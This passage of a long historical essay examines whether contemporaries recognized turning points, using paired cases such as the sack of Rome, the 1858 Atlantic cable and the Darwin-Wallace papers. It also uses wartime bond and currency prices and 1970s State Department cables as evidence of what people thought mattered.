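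No one has ever driven an atomic car. A reactor needs heavy shielding to protect the people near it, a problem the *New York Times*'s science editor had raised for power stations in 1939. The US government spent about a billion dollars on an atomic aeroplane before cancelling the project in 1961. Submarines could carry the weight, and USS *Nautilus* put to sea under atomic power in January 1955, sixteen years after the Navy's first grant offer. Someone who hailed "the atomic age" in 1945 was therefore right if they meant weapons but mostly wrong if they meant energy.

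People at the time also underestimated radiation. In September 1945 the *New Republic* ridiculed Japanese reports of contamination and suggested that Emperor Hirohito sit in the ruins and watch for mutant plants. The soil at Hiroshima was only lightly contaminated, because the bomb had exploded high in the air, but radiation from the explosion had killed many people. From 1954 the public gradually learned that fallout from hydrogen bomb tests was spreading around the world and getting into milk.

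The biggest surprise was probably that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945. In September 1945, 67% of Americans expected their country to fight another war within fifty years. It was fighting in Korea within five, but it did not use atomic bombs there. Cousins expected world government or ruin, and more than eighty years later neither has come. Even most people who hoped that the bomb would prevent a world war did not predict that several rival countries would own thousands of nuclear weapons and leave them unused for decades.

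### How the judgment has lasted

In 1999 the Newseum, an American journalism museum, asked American journalists and historians to rank the century's biggest news stories. They put the atomic bombings and the end of the war with Japan first, ahead of the moon landing. Their ranking agrees with the reaction of August 1945, but it is not an independent check, because the judges had grown up hearing that Hiroshima began a new age. The entry also combined the bomb with the end of the Second World War, and a list of news stories favours changes that happen on a particular day. The geologists who proposed beginning the Anthropocene with bomb plutonium reached a similar view from different evidence, though their colleagues rejected the proposal.

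The bomb's importance was easier to judge early than its value. Over the same period, the share of Americans who called its development a good thing fell from 69% in August 1945 to 55% in a later poll that TIME reported, and to 36% in 1998, when 61% called it a bad thing, according to Gallup.

### Why people recognized it so quickly

Most Americans learned of the bomb on the same day, from their president, who told them that it began a new era. They had read for years about raids in which hundreds of planes destroyed a city, so when one plane did it, they could see what had changed without waiting for statistics. Readers of novels and newspapers were also already familiar with the idea of an atomic bomb, unlike Darwin, who did not yet have the idea of past glaciation when he looked at Cwm Idwal.

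In 1939, fission had a clear date, front-page coverage and the confidence of leading physicists, but it had not destroyed anything outside a laboratory, and businesses were reluctant to lend researchers graphite. Fallout took years to alarm the public because people could not see it and federal officials played down the danger.

The first atomic bomb test shows how much the announcement mattered. It took place in the New Mexico desert before dawn on 16 July 1945, and people more than a hundred miles away saw the flash. The Army told local newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up, and they printed the story. Most witnesses had no way of knowing they had seen the start of the nuclear age until Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

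## Paired cases: turning points missed and events hailed too soon

Americans recognized within hours that the atomic bomb mattered. But people have celebrated other events that came to little, and ignored some that historians now put in textbooks. Both reactions are easier to interpret when they come from the same society, because people who called one event world-changing could have said the same of another.

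### Rome in 410 and 476

On 24 August 410 the Visigoths under Alaric entered Rome and plundered it for three days. No foreign enemy had taken the city in about 800 years. The biblical scholar Jerome, who heard the news in Bethlehem, wrote that the whole world had perished in one city. Pagans blamed the Christians for abandoning the old gods, and in about 413 Augustine, a bishop in north Africa, began *The City of God* to answer them, which took him some thirteen years.

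Not everyone shared Jerome's despair. Augustine told his congregation that God had perhaps punished Rome without destroying it. In 417 his follower Orosius claimed that, apart from a few burnt ruins, anyone who saw the crowds in the city would think nothing had happened. Both men were defending Christianity and had reason to play down the damage. Still, the western emperor Honorius had been safe in Ravenna during the sack, and the West had emperors for another 66 years after it.

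Odoacer, who led a revolt of barbarian troops, killed the general Orestes and in September 476 deposed Orestes's young son, Romulus Augustulus, the last western Roman emperor in Italy. He sent Romulus to live on a country estate with a generous allowance. In *A.D. 476*, Croke (1983) finds no western contemporary who commented on what the deposition meant.

Romulus was the ninth western emperor in less than 22 years, and Italy had repeatedly gone without one. The longest gap, after Libius Severus died in November 465, had lasted seventeen months. The vacancy after Romulus did not become the longest until February 478. Even then there was a lawful western emperor, Julius Nepos, whom Orestes had driven to Dalmatia in 475. Zeno, the emperor in Constantinople, recognized Nepos, and Odoacer minted coins in his name. The Roman senate told Zeno that one emperor was now enough for the whole empire,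 which Croke takes as a sign of resignation, at least for the time being.

The earliest definite statement that the western empire ended with Romulus comes from Marcellinus, who wrote a chronicle in Constantinople in about 518 or 519. The historian Eustathius of Epiphania may have said so up to fifteen years earlier, but his work is lost and we have only what a later writer seems to have taken from it. The first such statement therefore came between about 27 and 43 years after Romulus lost the throne, and neither man was writing in Italy.

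Many historians had accepted a different account by Marinus Wes, who argued in 1967 that the idea of the empire falling in 476 came from Symmachus, a Roman senator living unhappily under Gothic kings. Symmachus's history of Rome is lost, so Croke looked for clues in Marcellinus's chronicle. It names the eastern consul first each year and omits western consuls whom the eastern court had not recognized. It also treats western emperors as the eastern court did, with Majorian as only a junior emperor and Severus as a usurper. This suggests that Marcellinus relied on records from Constantinople. A Roman senator would more naturally have chosen 480, when Nepos died. Cassiodorus, who wrote a chronicle in Italy in 519, did not record a fall of the empire in 476, but he served the Gothic king Theoderic and may have preferred not to mention one.

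Eastern chroniclers did not settle on a single date either. Marcellinus also wrote that the western empire had fallen with the general Aetius in 454, and the later chronicler Theophanes suggested in one passage that it had no real emperor after 465. The date 476 may have lasted partly because it makes a good story. Several Byzantine writers noted that Rome had begun with one Romulus and ended with another, 1,303 years later.

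The events of 476 may also have deserved little attention. StrategyPage's review *Reinventing Imperial Ideology in Late Antiquity* points out that Rome had long ceased to be the working capital and that a Roman emperor still ruled in Constantinople. According to Croke, the senate gained influence under Odoacer and Theoderic. If so, people in Italy were right to treat the exile of a powerless boy as nothing special.

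People did notice the larger change, the loss of the western provinces over most of a century. Many lamented the empire's decline, and in the late fourth century the historian Ammianus had already remarked that Rome was sliding into old age. Later historians chose 476 as the date of the empire's end in the west, but people living through that year did not recognize it as the end.

### The news from the Indies

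Columbus reached the Caribbean in October 1492. His letter about the voyage appeared in Barcelona in the spring of 1493 and in Latin in Rome soon afterwards, and it went through about nine editions that year and some twenty by 1500. Readers learned of the discovery within months but didn't understand what it was, because Columbus believed he had found islands off Asia and they had little reason to doubt him.

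Rulers responded just as quickly. The pope granted the new lands to Castile in May 1493, and Columbus sailed again in September with seventeen ships. In June 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed on a line through the Atlantic to divide their discoveries. These serious commitments are better evidence of recognition than a reader's curiosity about a strange voyage.

J. H. Elliott argued in *The Old World and the New* (1970) that European thought changed much more slowly. The Spectator (1971) took him to mean that America's effect on European minds was minimal. In 1520, for example, Johannes Boemus published a survey of the world's peoples that covered only Africa, Asia and Europe, and printers reissued it for decades. Anthony Grafton follows Elliott's argument, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. In Grafton's account, scholars made America much less disturbing by giving it a biblical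 pedigree and a place in the existing geographies. Darwin missed the signs of a glacier at Cwm Idwal because he lacked a concept for it, whereas the ancient books gave these scholars so many ways to explain America that they could avoid rethinking anything.

Elliott later admitted that measurement had been one of his greatest difficulties. There is no standard for how quickly a society should come to terms with a continent it never expected. Sixty years may seem slow to a modern reader who knows what the Americas became, but quite fast given how few Europeans had been there.

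The strongest early claim came in 1552, when the Spanish priest Francisco López de Gómara called the discovery of the Indies the greatest event since the creation of the world, apart from the incarnation and death of its creator. Gómara had a reason to exaggerate, because he had close ties to Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico. The John Carter Brown Library's catalogue note on *La istoria de las Indias. y Conquista de Mexico* describes the chronicle as a heroic tale that treats Cortés as the equal of Alexander the Great.

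A letter printed under Amerigo Vespucci's name in about 1503 had already described a "new world", and in 1507 mapmakers in Lorraine labelled part of it "America". Europeans therefore took about eleven years after 1492 to say in print that this was a new part of the world, and about sixty to rank its discovery above almost everything else in history.

### The Atlantic cable of 1858

In the summer of 1858 New Yorkers celebrated a transatlantic telegraph cable as a turning point, but it failed within weeks. The businessman Cyrus Field announced on 5 August that two ships had laid the cable between Ireland and Newfoundland. On 16 August Queen Victoria sent President Buchanan a 98-word message. American Heritage reports that it took sixteen and a half hours to get through, or about ten minutes a word. A letter took more than a week by steamship.

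New York set off fireworks the next evening and accidentally burned the cupola off City Hall. The official celebration followed on 1 September. Burns, in *1858 Atlantic Cable New York Celebration*, quotes an estimate of 15,420 people in a procession more than four miles long. The organizing committee spent $25,000, not counting donations.

The speakers expected the cable to bring much more than faster news. The city's official account, McClenachan's *Detailed Report of the Proceedings Had in Commemoration of the Successful Laying*, reprints a message of 9 August in which Mayor Daniel Tiemann wrote that the cable "announces to the whole world the reign of lasting peace". The committee thought the cable might begin an era of revolutions that would probably be bloodless.

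The cable was already failing. American Heritage says it went dead on the day of the procession, while Royal Museums Greenwich (2011) says it had stopped completely by mid-September. The company's electrician had wrongly concluded that it needed high voltages, which probably hastened its failure. Some people now called Field a fraud, and rumours spread that the cable had been a hoax. These doubters were wrong too, and in July 1866 the steamship *Great Eastern* landed a cable that kept working, allowing news to cross the ocean in hours.

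The celebrations were therefore premature for that one cable, but they reflected a reasonable judgment about ocean telegraphy. McClenachan nearly made this distinction himself in a preface dated September 1858. He declined to discuss the value of the present cable, but said it had proved that people could lay a cable of any length and send messages through it, and that time would show which materials worked best. He was right, though he may have been making the best of bad news.

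The forecast of peace was much less accurate. Americans were fighting a civil war within three years, and Prussia and Austria had just fought each other when the 1866 cable came ashore. Tiemann's narrower prediction, that the cable would help keep the peace between Britain and the United States, looks better, because the two countries have not gone to war since. But they came close in 1861, when no cable was working, and nobody knows how much the later cables helped. The speakers of 1858, like the people who expected atomic cars, recognized an important technology but misjudged much of what it would do.

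### The Linnean Society, 1858 to 1859

On 1 July 1858, five weeks before Field's announcement, members of the Linnean Society of London heard papers by Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace at a meeting that neither man attended. The two naturalists had independently worked out natural selection. Living things vary and produce more young than can survive, so those with helpful variations leave more offspring, and the population changes over many generations.

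Thomas Bell, president of the Linnean Society, reviewed the year in an address on 24 May 1859. In the text the society printed, he said the year had not produced any of the "striking discoveries which at once revolutionize" a department of science. The remark has made him famous as the man who failed to notice evolution.

Bell clearly had the idea of a scientific revolution, since in the same address he named Bacon and Newton as men who had brought about great changes. He also said that the electric telegraph would do more for the condition and welfare of mankind than any other practical application of science. The Atlantic cable had failed about eight months earlier, so he was thinking of the invention rather than the celebrations.

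Bell's full address makes him look less foolish. He said that even the greatest discoveries usually grow out of many earlier hints. He declined to single out any of the year's papers because it would be unfair and because some of the most interesting were on subjects "still under controversy". He may have had Darwin and Wallace in mind. He was also right that nothing had changed "at once", since their papers had had very little effect by the following May. According to *famous Linnean Society meeting* (2022), the papers presented natural selection but said little about how new species arise, so his judgment may deserve another look.

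Other reactions from the time were also muted or hostile. In February 1859 Samuel Haughton, a geologist in Dublin, said the theory was a truism if taken literally and contrary to fact if it meant anything more. The botanist Joseph Hooker recalled intense interest at the meeting, but he was Darwin's close friend and was writing decades later. At least one reader, the naturalist Henry Tristram, did see the value of the idea and used it in 1859, before Darwin's book came out, to explain the colours of desert birds.

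That book, *On the Origin of Species*, appeared on 24 November 1859, six months after Bell spoke. Near the end, Darwin predicted that once naturalists accepted such views, "there will be a considerable revolution in natural history". Most naturalists accepted evolution within about fifteen years, though many doubted until the 1930s that natural selection was its main cause. The Linnean Society also came to recognize the meeting's importance. Its volume *The Darwin-Wallace Celebration* (1908) records the event it held on the fiftieth anniversary, which included a new medal.

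### Cohen's tests for a scientific revolution

In *Revolution in Science* (1985), the historian I. Bernard Cohen uses testimony like Bell's and Darwin's to help decide whether a scientific revolution took place. He asks first whether scientists at the time called the change a revolution. He then looks at later writings in the field, the judgments of historians, and the views of working scientists today. If all four agree, he is confident that there was a revolution. The model case is the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who announced a revolution in chemistry in the late eighteenth century and whose successors have agreed with him.

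Natural selection would probably have failed Cohen's first test in May 1859, and the telegraph would have done better. By the end of November, natural selection could have passed on Darwin's own word, although he was only predicting a revolution. The result depends on when the historian stops collecting testimony and on whether the test is applied to the two short papers or the book.

The reviewer objects that the event itself should decide the matter, and gives two awkward examples. In the 1790s doctors began to locate diseases in particular organs instead of blaming an imbalance of fluids. Nobody seems to have called this a revolution at the time, so it does not appear in Cohen's book. In 1810 the chemist Humphry Davy showed that chlorine is an element, which overturned Lavoisier's theory of acids. A Harvard professor hailed this in 1817 as a second revolution in chemistry, but later chemists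 and historians stopped calling it one.

Because of these exclusions, Cohen's tests can't measure how well people recognize revolutions. His first test removes misses like the change in medicine, and the other three remove false alarms. Only hits remain, so recall and precision are both 100% no matter how well the scientists judged. Sewell's definition of a historical event also rules out misses, but not false alarms.

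The result of the third test can also change long after the event. *AGAINST evolution and revolution* argues that historians should stop speaking of a Darwinian revolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, many historians now doubt that even the changes from Copernicus to Newton formed a single revolution. If such doubts spread, natural selection could fail Cohen's test.

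### How much can five cases prove?

The five events in these pairs are hard to classify, because most of them can reasonably go in more than one box:

| Event | Reaction at the time | Harsh reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sack of Rome, 410 | Outcry | False alarm: the western empire survived | Hit: the western empire was breaking up |
| Fall of Romulus, 476 | Almost none | Miss: the line of emperors in Italy ended | Correct dismissal: little else changed |
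| Columbus's voyage, 1492 | Quick printing, treaties | Hit | Hit |
| Atlantic cable, 1858 | Jubilation | False alarm: it soon failed | Hit: cables did link the continents |
| Darwin and Wallace's papers, 1858 | Very little | Miss: they announced natural selection | Correct dismissal: the book made the difference |

On the harsh reading, people recognized one of three real turning points, and only one of the three events they hailed was a real turning point, so recall and precision are both 33%. On the generous reading of the same facts, both are 100%.

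Even if historians agreed on the labels, these cases could not show how often people are right, because writers chose them for being surprising. A society that judges 1,000 events and gets 95% of them right still makes 50 mistakes, enough to fill a book. Bell's address has the same problem. If a scientific society hears a revolutionary paper once in fifty years, a president who reports every May that nothing revolutionary happened will be right 49 times out of 50, but people will repeat only the speech that was wrong.

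The witnesses in each pair also differ. Jerome and Augustine were among the most prolific writers of their age, while much less survives from Italy in the 470s. The crowd on Broadway and the naturalists in London had different interests. Bell is the most useful witness because he praised the telegraph and passed over natural selection in the same speech.

A few cases can still disprove a general claim. Bell's speech shows that someone can fail to mention a revolution even when he has the concept and an obvious occasion to use it, and the cable shows that people can hold a huge celebration for something that is about to break.

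The cases also suggest that people responded to events that were dramatic and easy to grasp in a sentence, such as the sack of Rome and the landing of the cable. They passed over events that looked familiar, such as the fall of another emperor or another evening of scientific papers. Five cases cannot test this explanation, since someone could easily pick five others that fit it badly.

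## Market prices: what investors treated as turning points in wars

People who traded currencies and bonds during a war lost money if they misjudged an event, unlike the speakers who promised lasting peace in 1858, who lost nothing when the Atlantic cable failed. Newspapers printed the prices traders paid, with dates, and economists have used them to work out which events investors treated as turning points. A price series also covers every week of a war, including weeks that historians usually pass over, so it can show which events investors wrongly treated as turning points as well as which turning points they missed.

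### What a greenback was worth

In February 1862, ten months into the American Civil War, Congress authorized a paper currency, known as greenbacks, that the Treasury would not exchange for gold. Merchants still needed gold to pay foreign suppliers and customs duties, so a market known as the Gold Room developed in New York, where traders exchanged greenbacks and gold.

Most people expected the government to redeem greenbacks for gold, one for one, at some point after the war. A longer and more expensive war made this less likely, because the government might have to print more notes to pay for it and then redeem them at a lower rate. *Turning Points in the Civil War* (Willard, Guinnane and Rosen, 1996) therefore uses the price of a greenback in gold to track what traders thought of the Union's prospects.

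Suppose traders see a 70% chance that a greenback will eventually be exchanged for a full gold dollar and a 30% chance that it will bring only 20 cents in gold. Ignoring the delay before payment, the greenback is worth 76 cents. If a victory raises the chance of full payment to 80%, it is worth 84 cents, or 10.5% more. A historian can infer from the rise that traders thought the victory was important, even if none of them left a written account.

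The inference is less exact than this example suggests, because traders also cared about how long they would have to wait. At 6% interest, a gold dollar certain to arrive in five years is worth about 75 cents today, the same as a three-in-four chance of a dollar tomorrow. The government redeemed greenbacks in full, but not until January 1879.

One contemporary listed clergymen, dentists, farmers and army paymasters among the gold traders. Some traders had inside information. An official's private secretary got war news twenty hours before the public and telegraphed "buy" or "sell" to his broker. Abraham Lincoln said of the gold traders, "I wish every one of them had his devilish head shot off!" In June 1864 the government closed the Gold Room for about two weeks. Two days after the order, the greenback fell 7.6%, one of its largest one-day moves of the war.

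### Seven lasting shifts

In 1903, the economist Wesley Mitchell plotted greenback prices and looked for the news behind each movement. But newspapers always contain some news, so anyone who looks for an explanation this way will find one. Willard and colleagues instead used the prices to choose the dates before looking up what had happened.

They also separated lasting shifts from "blips," jumps that soon reverse. A shift had to last at least 50 trading days to count as a turning point. When the Union won at Chattanooga in November 1863, the greenback rose 3.17% on the next trading day but lost nearly all of that gain within a few days, so they counted it as a blip.

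To find these shifts, they took 100 trading days at a time and predicted each day's price from the prices of the previous twelve days. They then moved the window forward one day at a time until they had covered the whole war. In the stretches where the predictions fitted worst, they looked for the date of the clearest lasting step up or down, much as Pereira did with cotton output. The 50-day minimum was partly arbitrary. A longer one would miss shifts that a later event reversed, and a shorter one would count brief blips, but using 80 days gave basically the same dates.

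| Date | Immediate shift | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 1862 | −0.44% | Battle of Antietam; Lincoln announces the Emancipation Proclamation |
| 8 January 1863 | −1.40% | A congressional committee proposes $300 million more in greenbacks |
| 6 July 1863 | +1.56% | Union victories at Gettysburg and Vicksburg |
| 27 August 1863 | −0.63% | Unknown |
| 12 July 1864 | +4.80% | A Confederate army retreats from Washington |
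| 24 August 1864 | +0.40% | Rumours that Lincoln would agree to a peace conference |
| 8 March 1865 | +2.60% | Unknown |

The percentages look small because they measure only the first day's effect. Each day's price depended heavily on earlier prices, so a shift kept growing over the following days. After Gettysburg and Vicksburg, the greenback rose about 13% in a few days and kept the gain for weeks.

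Newspapers and traders sometimes disagreed about the same event. The *New York Herald* called Antietam a turning point and said the backbone of the rebellion was broken, yet the greenback fell. Willard and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the Emancipation Proclamation, which ended any hope of a settlement that left slavery in place and so implied a longer and more expensive war. If they are right, traders thought the proclamation important because of the cost of a longer war, though the price doesn't show what they thought of freeing the slaves.

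The largest shift came when General Jubal Early turned back from Washington. He had come within five miles of the White House on 11 July 1864, while most of the city's defenders were away besieging Petersburg in Virginia. Historians usually treat the raid as minor. Willard and colleagues suggest that the percentage exaggerates the reaction because the greenback was worth so little by then, and that the change in cents was smaller than at Gettysburg. But a greenback was worth about 35 cents in gold in July 1864 and about 70 a year earlier, so their own estimates imply a shift of roughly 1.7 cents for Early's retreat and 1.1 cents for Gettysburg. Their other explanation is better. Gettysburg made a Union victory more likely but a negotiated peace less likely, so traders expected the Union to win a more expensive war, whereas Early's retreat was simply good news. The retreat may not have caused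 the whole shift, because the new Treasury secretary had also just met New York's bankers and the Gold Room had only recently reopened.

The two shifts with no known cause are unlikely to be due to chance. The test statistic for every shift was above 20, and in simulated prices with no real shifts it exceeded 13.4 only 1% of the time. On 4 July 1864, the *New York Times* described the traders as "men as blind as bats to what may happen next month or next week". Willard and colleagues chose not to look for explanations and accept that some lasting price changes may have none.

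Several famous events were not turning points in the greenback's price. Neither the Confederate victory at the Second Battle of Bull Run in August 1862 nor Lincoln's removal of General George McClellan that November caused even a small movement. After Lincoln's re-election in 1864, the greenback dipped by a few per cent and recovered two days later. Traders may have expected him to win, but it is harder to argue that they expected the defeat at Bull Run. They may have thought that one more defeat changed little about the eventual cost of the war.

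Small shifts are also hard to date. Willard and colleagues cite a calculation that a shift of 1.5 can be dated to within about four days and a shift of 0.75 to within about fifteen. Three of their seven shifts are smaller than 0.75. The Union's capture of Atlanta on 2 September 1864, which historians do regard as a turning point, could therefore have caused the shift dated to 24 August.

### Confederate bonds and Canadian shares

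Investors in London did react to the fall of Atlanta. In March 1863 the Confederacy sold bonds in Europe that holders could exchange for cotton at sixpence a pound, a fraction of its wartime price in Liverpool. But holders had to get the cotton out through the Union blockade. Brown and Burdekin (2000), in *Turning Points in the U.S. Civil War*, found two lasting shifts in the bonds' price, one after news of Gettysburg and Vicksburg and one after news of Atlanta.

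The bonds had more than doubled in price between December 1863 and September 1864, although the Confederacy was losing. Brown and Burdekin attribute this to the Union's slow progress and the chance that McClellan would beat Lincoln in the presidential election on a peace platform. Marc Weidenmier argued instead that the bonds rose because the price of cotton did. Evidence from Amsterdam, where other Confederate bonds traded, fits his explanation fairly well. Burdekin and Ye (2025), in *Turning Points in the American Civil War*, report that the Amsterdam prices implied a chance of Confederate victory of less than 20% at the start of 1864 and less than 3% at the end. Hopes may still have risen briefly in the summer, so both explanations could be partly true.

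Estimates like these assume that a side repays its debts if it wins and not if it loses, so the price of its bonds gives the odds of victory. *Predicting Winners in Civil Wars* applies this method to several wars and finds that investors never gave the Confederacy much more than a 40% chance of survival. In the Chinese civil war, investors were predicting a Communist victory three years before it happened. They foresaw a turning point, which few people who lived through the spread of printing or the Industrial Revolution did.

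The Confederacy also had its own paper money, the grayback. In *Turning Points in the U.S. Civil War*, Weidenmier (2002) collected 486 Richmond prices from more than a dozen newspapers and found that graybacks had different turning points from greenbacks. A bloody but indecisive battle can lower both currencies at once, because it makes the war more expensive for both sides.

Burdekin and Ye tested the weekly share price of the Canada Company, which sold land to settlers in what is now Ontario, and found four shifts during the American Civil War. The first was a recovery around the end of 1861. That November an American naval captain had seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship, and Britain prepared for a war in which the United States might have invaded Canada. The shares rose after the United States released the envoys. Gettysburg produced no lasting shift, but the shares rose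 again from April 1864, fell after the Union captured Atlanta, and rose from February 1865.

| Market | What investors wanted | July 1863 | August–September 1864 | Early 1865 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenbacks, New York | A cheaper war and repayment in gold | Up | Up slightly, 24 August | Up, 8 March |
| Confederate cotton bonds, London | Confederate survival and access to cotton | Down | Down, 17 September | Down, first week of March |
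| Canada Company shares | Peace with the United States and a short war | No shift | Down, 17 September | Up, from 11 February |

Burdekin and Ye suggest that Atlanta hurt the Canadian shares because it saved Lincoln's presidency and ended talk of an armistice, so the war would go on into 1865. They explain the rise in April 1864 by a new Union offensive that might end the war and by General Grant's decision to stop exchanging prisoners. Their account of Atlanta is plausible, but a rise could have been explained just as easily by saying that Atlanta brought the end of the war nearer. Because a sensible explanation can be found for a movement in either direction, the date of a movement is better evidence than the explanation given for it.

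Comparing markets can help explain the puzzling greenback shift of 8 March 1865. Confederate bonds had fallen in London in the first week of March, and the Canadian shares had begun to rise in February. There was no working Atlantic cable, so London was reacting to news more than a week old, perhaps the fall of Charleston on 18 February. All three markets moved within a month of each other, each in the direction that an approaching Union victory would imply. This suggests that investors were concluding that the war was nearly over before General Lee surrendered on 9 April.

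The greenback's rise in July 1863 fits the best-known account of the war's turning point, but historians disagree about that account. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Gettysburg at 150 (Vicksburg, too)*, the historian Bruce Levine says that neither Gettysburg nor Vicksburg was the turning point, because neither victory guaranteed that the Union would win.

### German bonds in Zurich, 1933 to 1948

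Most governments controlled or closed their bond markets during the Second World War. Switzerland, which was neutral, let investors go on trading the bonds of both sides for nearly the whole war. Frey and Kucher (2000), in *History as Reflected in Capital Markets*, searched the monthly prices of German, Austrian, French, Belgian and Swiss government bonds for lasting shifts, using a method close to that of Willard and colleagues. For each country they measured the change relative to all the government bonds traded there. German bonds had six shifts:

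| Month | Change | Event Frey and Kucher match to it |
|---|---|---|
| July 1936 | +8% | Berlin Olympics |
| March 1939 | −17% | Germany invades the rest of Czechoslovakia |
| September 1939 | −39% | Germany invades Poland |
| December 1941 | −5% | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor; Germany declares war on the United States |
| November 1942 | −7% | Soviet counteroffensive at Stalingrad |
| February 1945 | −34% | Yalta Conference |

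Germany's surrender in May 1945 is not on the list. By then Germany's defeat could have surprised nobody, so traders had already priced it in. They cared more about who would repay the bonds. At Yalta the Allies agreed to demand unconditional surrender and to divide Germany into occupation zones, which left it unclear whether there would be a German government to pay. The bonds later fell as low as 15% of their face value. West Germany resumed full payments in 1954, and by the end of 1955 the price was back to almost 100%.

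Frey and Kucher's test found no shift in German bond prices relative to their index of all the bonds, which means only that German bonds did not move very differently from the rest. It does not support their broader claim that the surrender did not affect German bond prices at all. The index rose 4.3% in April 1945, so German bonds would have fallen relative to it if their prices had not changed.

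Traders reacted to the Battle of Stalingrad in November 1942, when Soviet troops surrounded the German army, and not in February 1943, when the trapped soldiers surrendered. Some historians prefer the later date, but the surrender only made the outcome official. Investors showed less foresight in July 1936, when prices rose. If the Olympics caused the rise, investors took a well-staged sporting event as a sign that Germany was peaceful, and Germany started a world war three years later.

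Some of the matches between price shifts and events are doubtful. Frey and Kucher attribute a 4% fall in French bonds in May 1936 to Germany's occupation of the Rhineland. But German troops had marched in that March, and traders who got their news quickly would hardly have waited two months to react. France's election of a left-wing government, the Popular Front, in early May seems a likelier cause. As with greenbacks, a few shifts had no obvious explanation, including a 14% fall in French bonds in January 1946.

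### Did investors see war coming?

The 39% fall in German bonds in September 1939 shows that investors thought the war was very bad for German debt. Many of them must still have hoped there would be no war, because otherwise the bonds would have fallen earlier.

Suppose a bond will be worth 50 francs if peace lasts and 20 if war comes. If traders think war is 90% likely, the bond sells for 23 francs, and the outbreak cuts its price by 13%. If they think war is only 10% likely, it sells for 47 francs, and the outbreak cuts its price by 57%. A large fall on the day of an event therefore suggests that traders thought the event was important but had not expected it. A small fall could mean that they had expected it or that they thought it was unimportant.

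Historians of the Nordic countries have generally held that few people there felt the threat of war increase between 1938 and early 1940. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940. Waldenström and Frey (2008), in *Did Nordic Countries Recognize the Gathering Storm of World War II?*, looked for sudden shifts in Nordic government bond yields, which rise when investors want more compensation for risk. They found significant increases around the main events leading to war and concluded that some of the standard history needs revising.

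Bondholders saw a risk that historians had thought almost nobody saw, though they did not necessarily expect an invasion. For the bond in the example, a rise in the chance of war from 5% to 15% would cut the price by 6%, an easily visible drop, even though traders would still think peace nearly six times as likely as war. The public may have felt safe while investors worried, since investors had money at stake and read the foreign news closely. Or people may have worried without saying so, like some of the Americans who told interviewers in 1946 that they left the bomb to the government.

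Investors did much worse in 1914. Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, found that political events moved bond prices in London much less between 1881 and 1914 than they had between 1843 and 1880. Investors apparently did not anticipate the First World War, despite the series of international crises that preceded it. According to History News Network, the financial press did not consider the possibility of war until 22 July 1914, more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and six days before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. When investors understood the danger, so many tried to sell at once that stock markets around the world closed, and London's stayed shut for the rest of the year.

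In terms of the four grades, they understood the consequences of a war without foreseeing one. Ferguson (2005), an earlier version of the article, quotes editors of *The Economist* who thought it obvious that a major European war would force governments to borrow heavily and push up interest rates. Ferguson (2020), in *1914 and 2020*, adds that the war surprised most people despite many warnings.

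Calm prices in June 1914 are weaker evidence of complacency than they look. Suppose a great war would cut the value of a British government bond by 20%, and investors raise their estimate of the chance of war from 1% to 5%. The price should fall by only 0.8%, too little to distinguish from an ordinary week's movement. Earlier crises had also ended without a general war, so an investor who sold in each of them would have lost money repeatedly. Investors therefore had reason to stay calm for much of the period before July 1914, but much less reason in the three weeks after the assassination, when the chance of war was rising fast.

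### What prices leave out

A bond price reflects the chance of getting paid, and an event can transform a country without affecting that chance. The Reform Act of 1832 gave many more British men the vote, and most historians consider it a turning point in the country's politics. *Views from the Sovereign Bond Market* finds that yields on British government bonds rose sharply around the Reform Acts of 1832 and 1867, then returned to their earlier levels. Under Willard and colleagues' rule, both would count as blips. Bondholders had feared that reform would endanger their interest payments, and prices recovered when it didn't, even though the political system had changed permanently.

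Ferguson (2008) notes that people called the attacks of 11 September 2001 this generation's Pearl Harbor, while American share prices reacted only briefly. Both reactions may have been right, since the attacks could have been a turning point in wars and foreign policy while doing little lasting damage to company profits.

Prices also tend to be missing when they would be most informative. Trading in Zurich stopped on 10 May 1940, the day Germany attacked France and Belgium, and did not resume until July. French and Belgian bonds did not trade again until the following February, by which time they had lost about a third of their value. On 9 July 1863, less than a week after Gettysburg, a Richmond newspaper explained that gold trading had paused because of the great military events under way. These closures are a sign that people thought something large was happening, but they left no price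 change to measure at the time.

Slow changes are the hardest to detect. If a currency gained 0.1% every trading day for 250 days, it would be worth 28% more at the end without a single day that stood out. Willard and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a change like this. German bonds in Zurich fell fairly steadily from the second half of 1941 as investors lost faith in a German victory, but Frey and Kucher's test detected only two shifts in that decline, of 5% and 7%, before the Yalta Conference in February 1945.

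British government bond prices have the same problem as a guide to the Industrial Revolution. Bondholders received the same fixed interest whether or not the cotton industry grew, and war with France affected the government's ability to pay much more visibly than a spinning mill did. Faster growth might still have affected bond prices indirectly by raising interest rates, an argument some economists now apply to AI. Share prices are a better guide because shareholders gain when a company does well, and researchers have used them to value patents. But Arkwright's mills and the firm that sold Watt's engines were private partnerships with no publicly traded shares, so we can't use market prices to see what investors thought of them in 1785.

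## Diplomatic cables, patents and papers judged twice

Bond and currency prices show what investors thought during wars, when everyone knew that something important was happening. The State Department's cables also cover ordinary days, when most of the news was trivial. People also judged patents and scientific papers both when they appeared and later, which allows rougher comparisons.

### Two million cables from the 1970s

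In the 1970s, American embassies and the State Department sent each other most of their important news by cable. The department began storing cables electronically in 1973. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,952,029 cables from 1973 to 1979. Most dealt with routine business such as officials' travel plans and embassy receptions, so the collection includes the many dull events that histories leave out.

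Senders marked their cables for handling but did not rate their historical importance. "Cherokee" meant that the president or the secretary of state should see a cable, "flash" that it was very urgent, and "eyes only" that few people should read it. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and picked 22 markings and filing details that seemed to show how important the sender thought the contents were. They gave each one a weight, negative for signs of routine or administrative business, and scored every cable by adding up the weights that applied to it.

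The researchers took the later judgment from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official record of American foreign policy. Government historians compile it decades after the events, and the law requires it to be thorough, accurate and reliable. The historians chose 1,723 of the cables, about one in 1,133.

The markings contained some information. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned events that still look like the most important of those years, including the Iranian Revolution, the second treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia.

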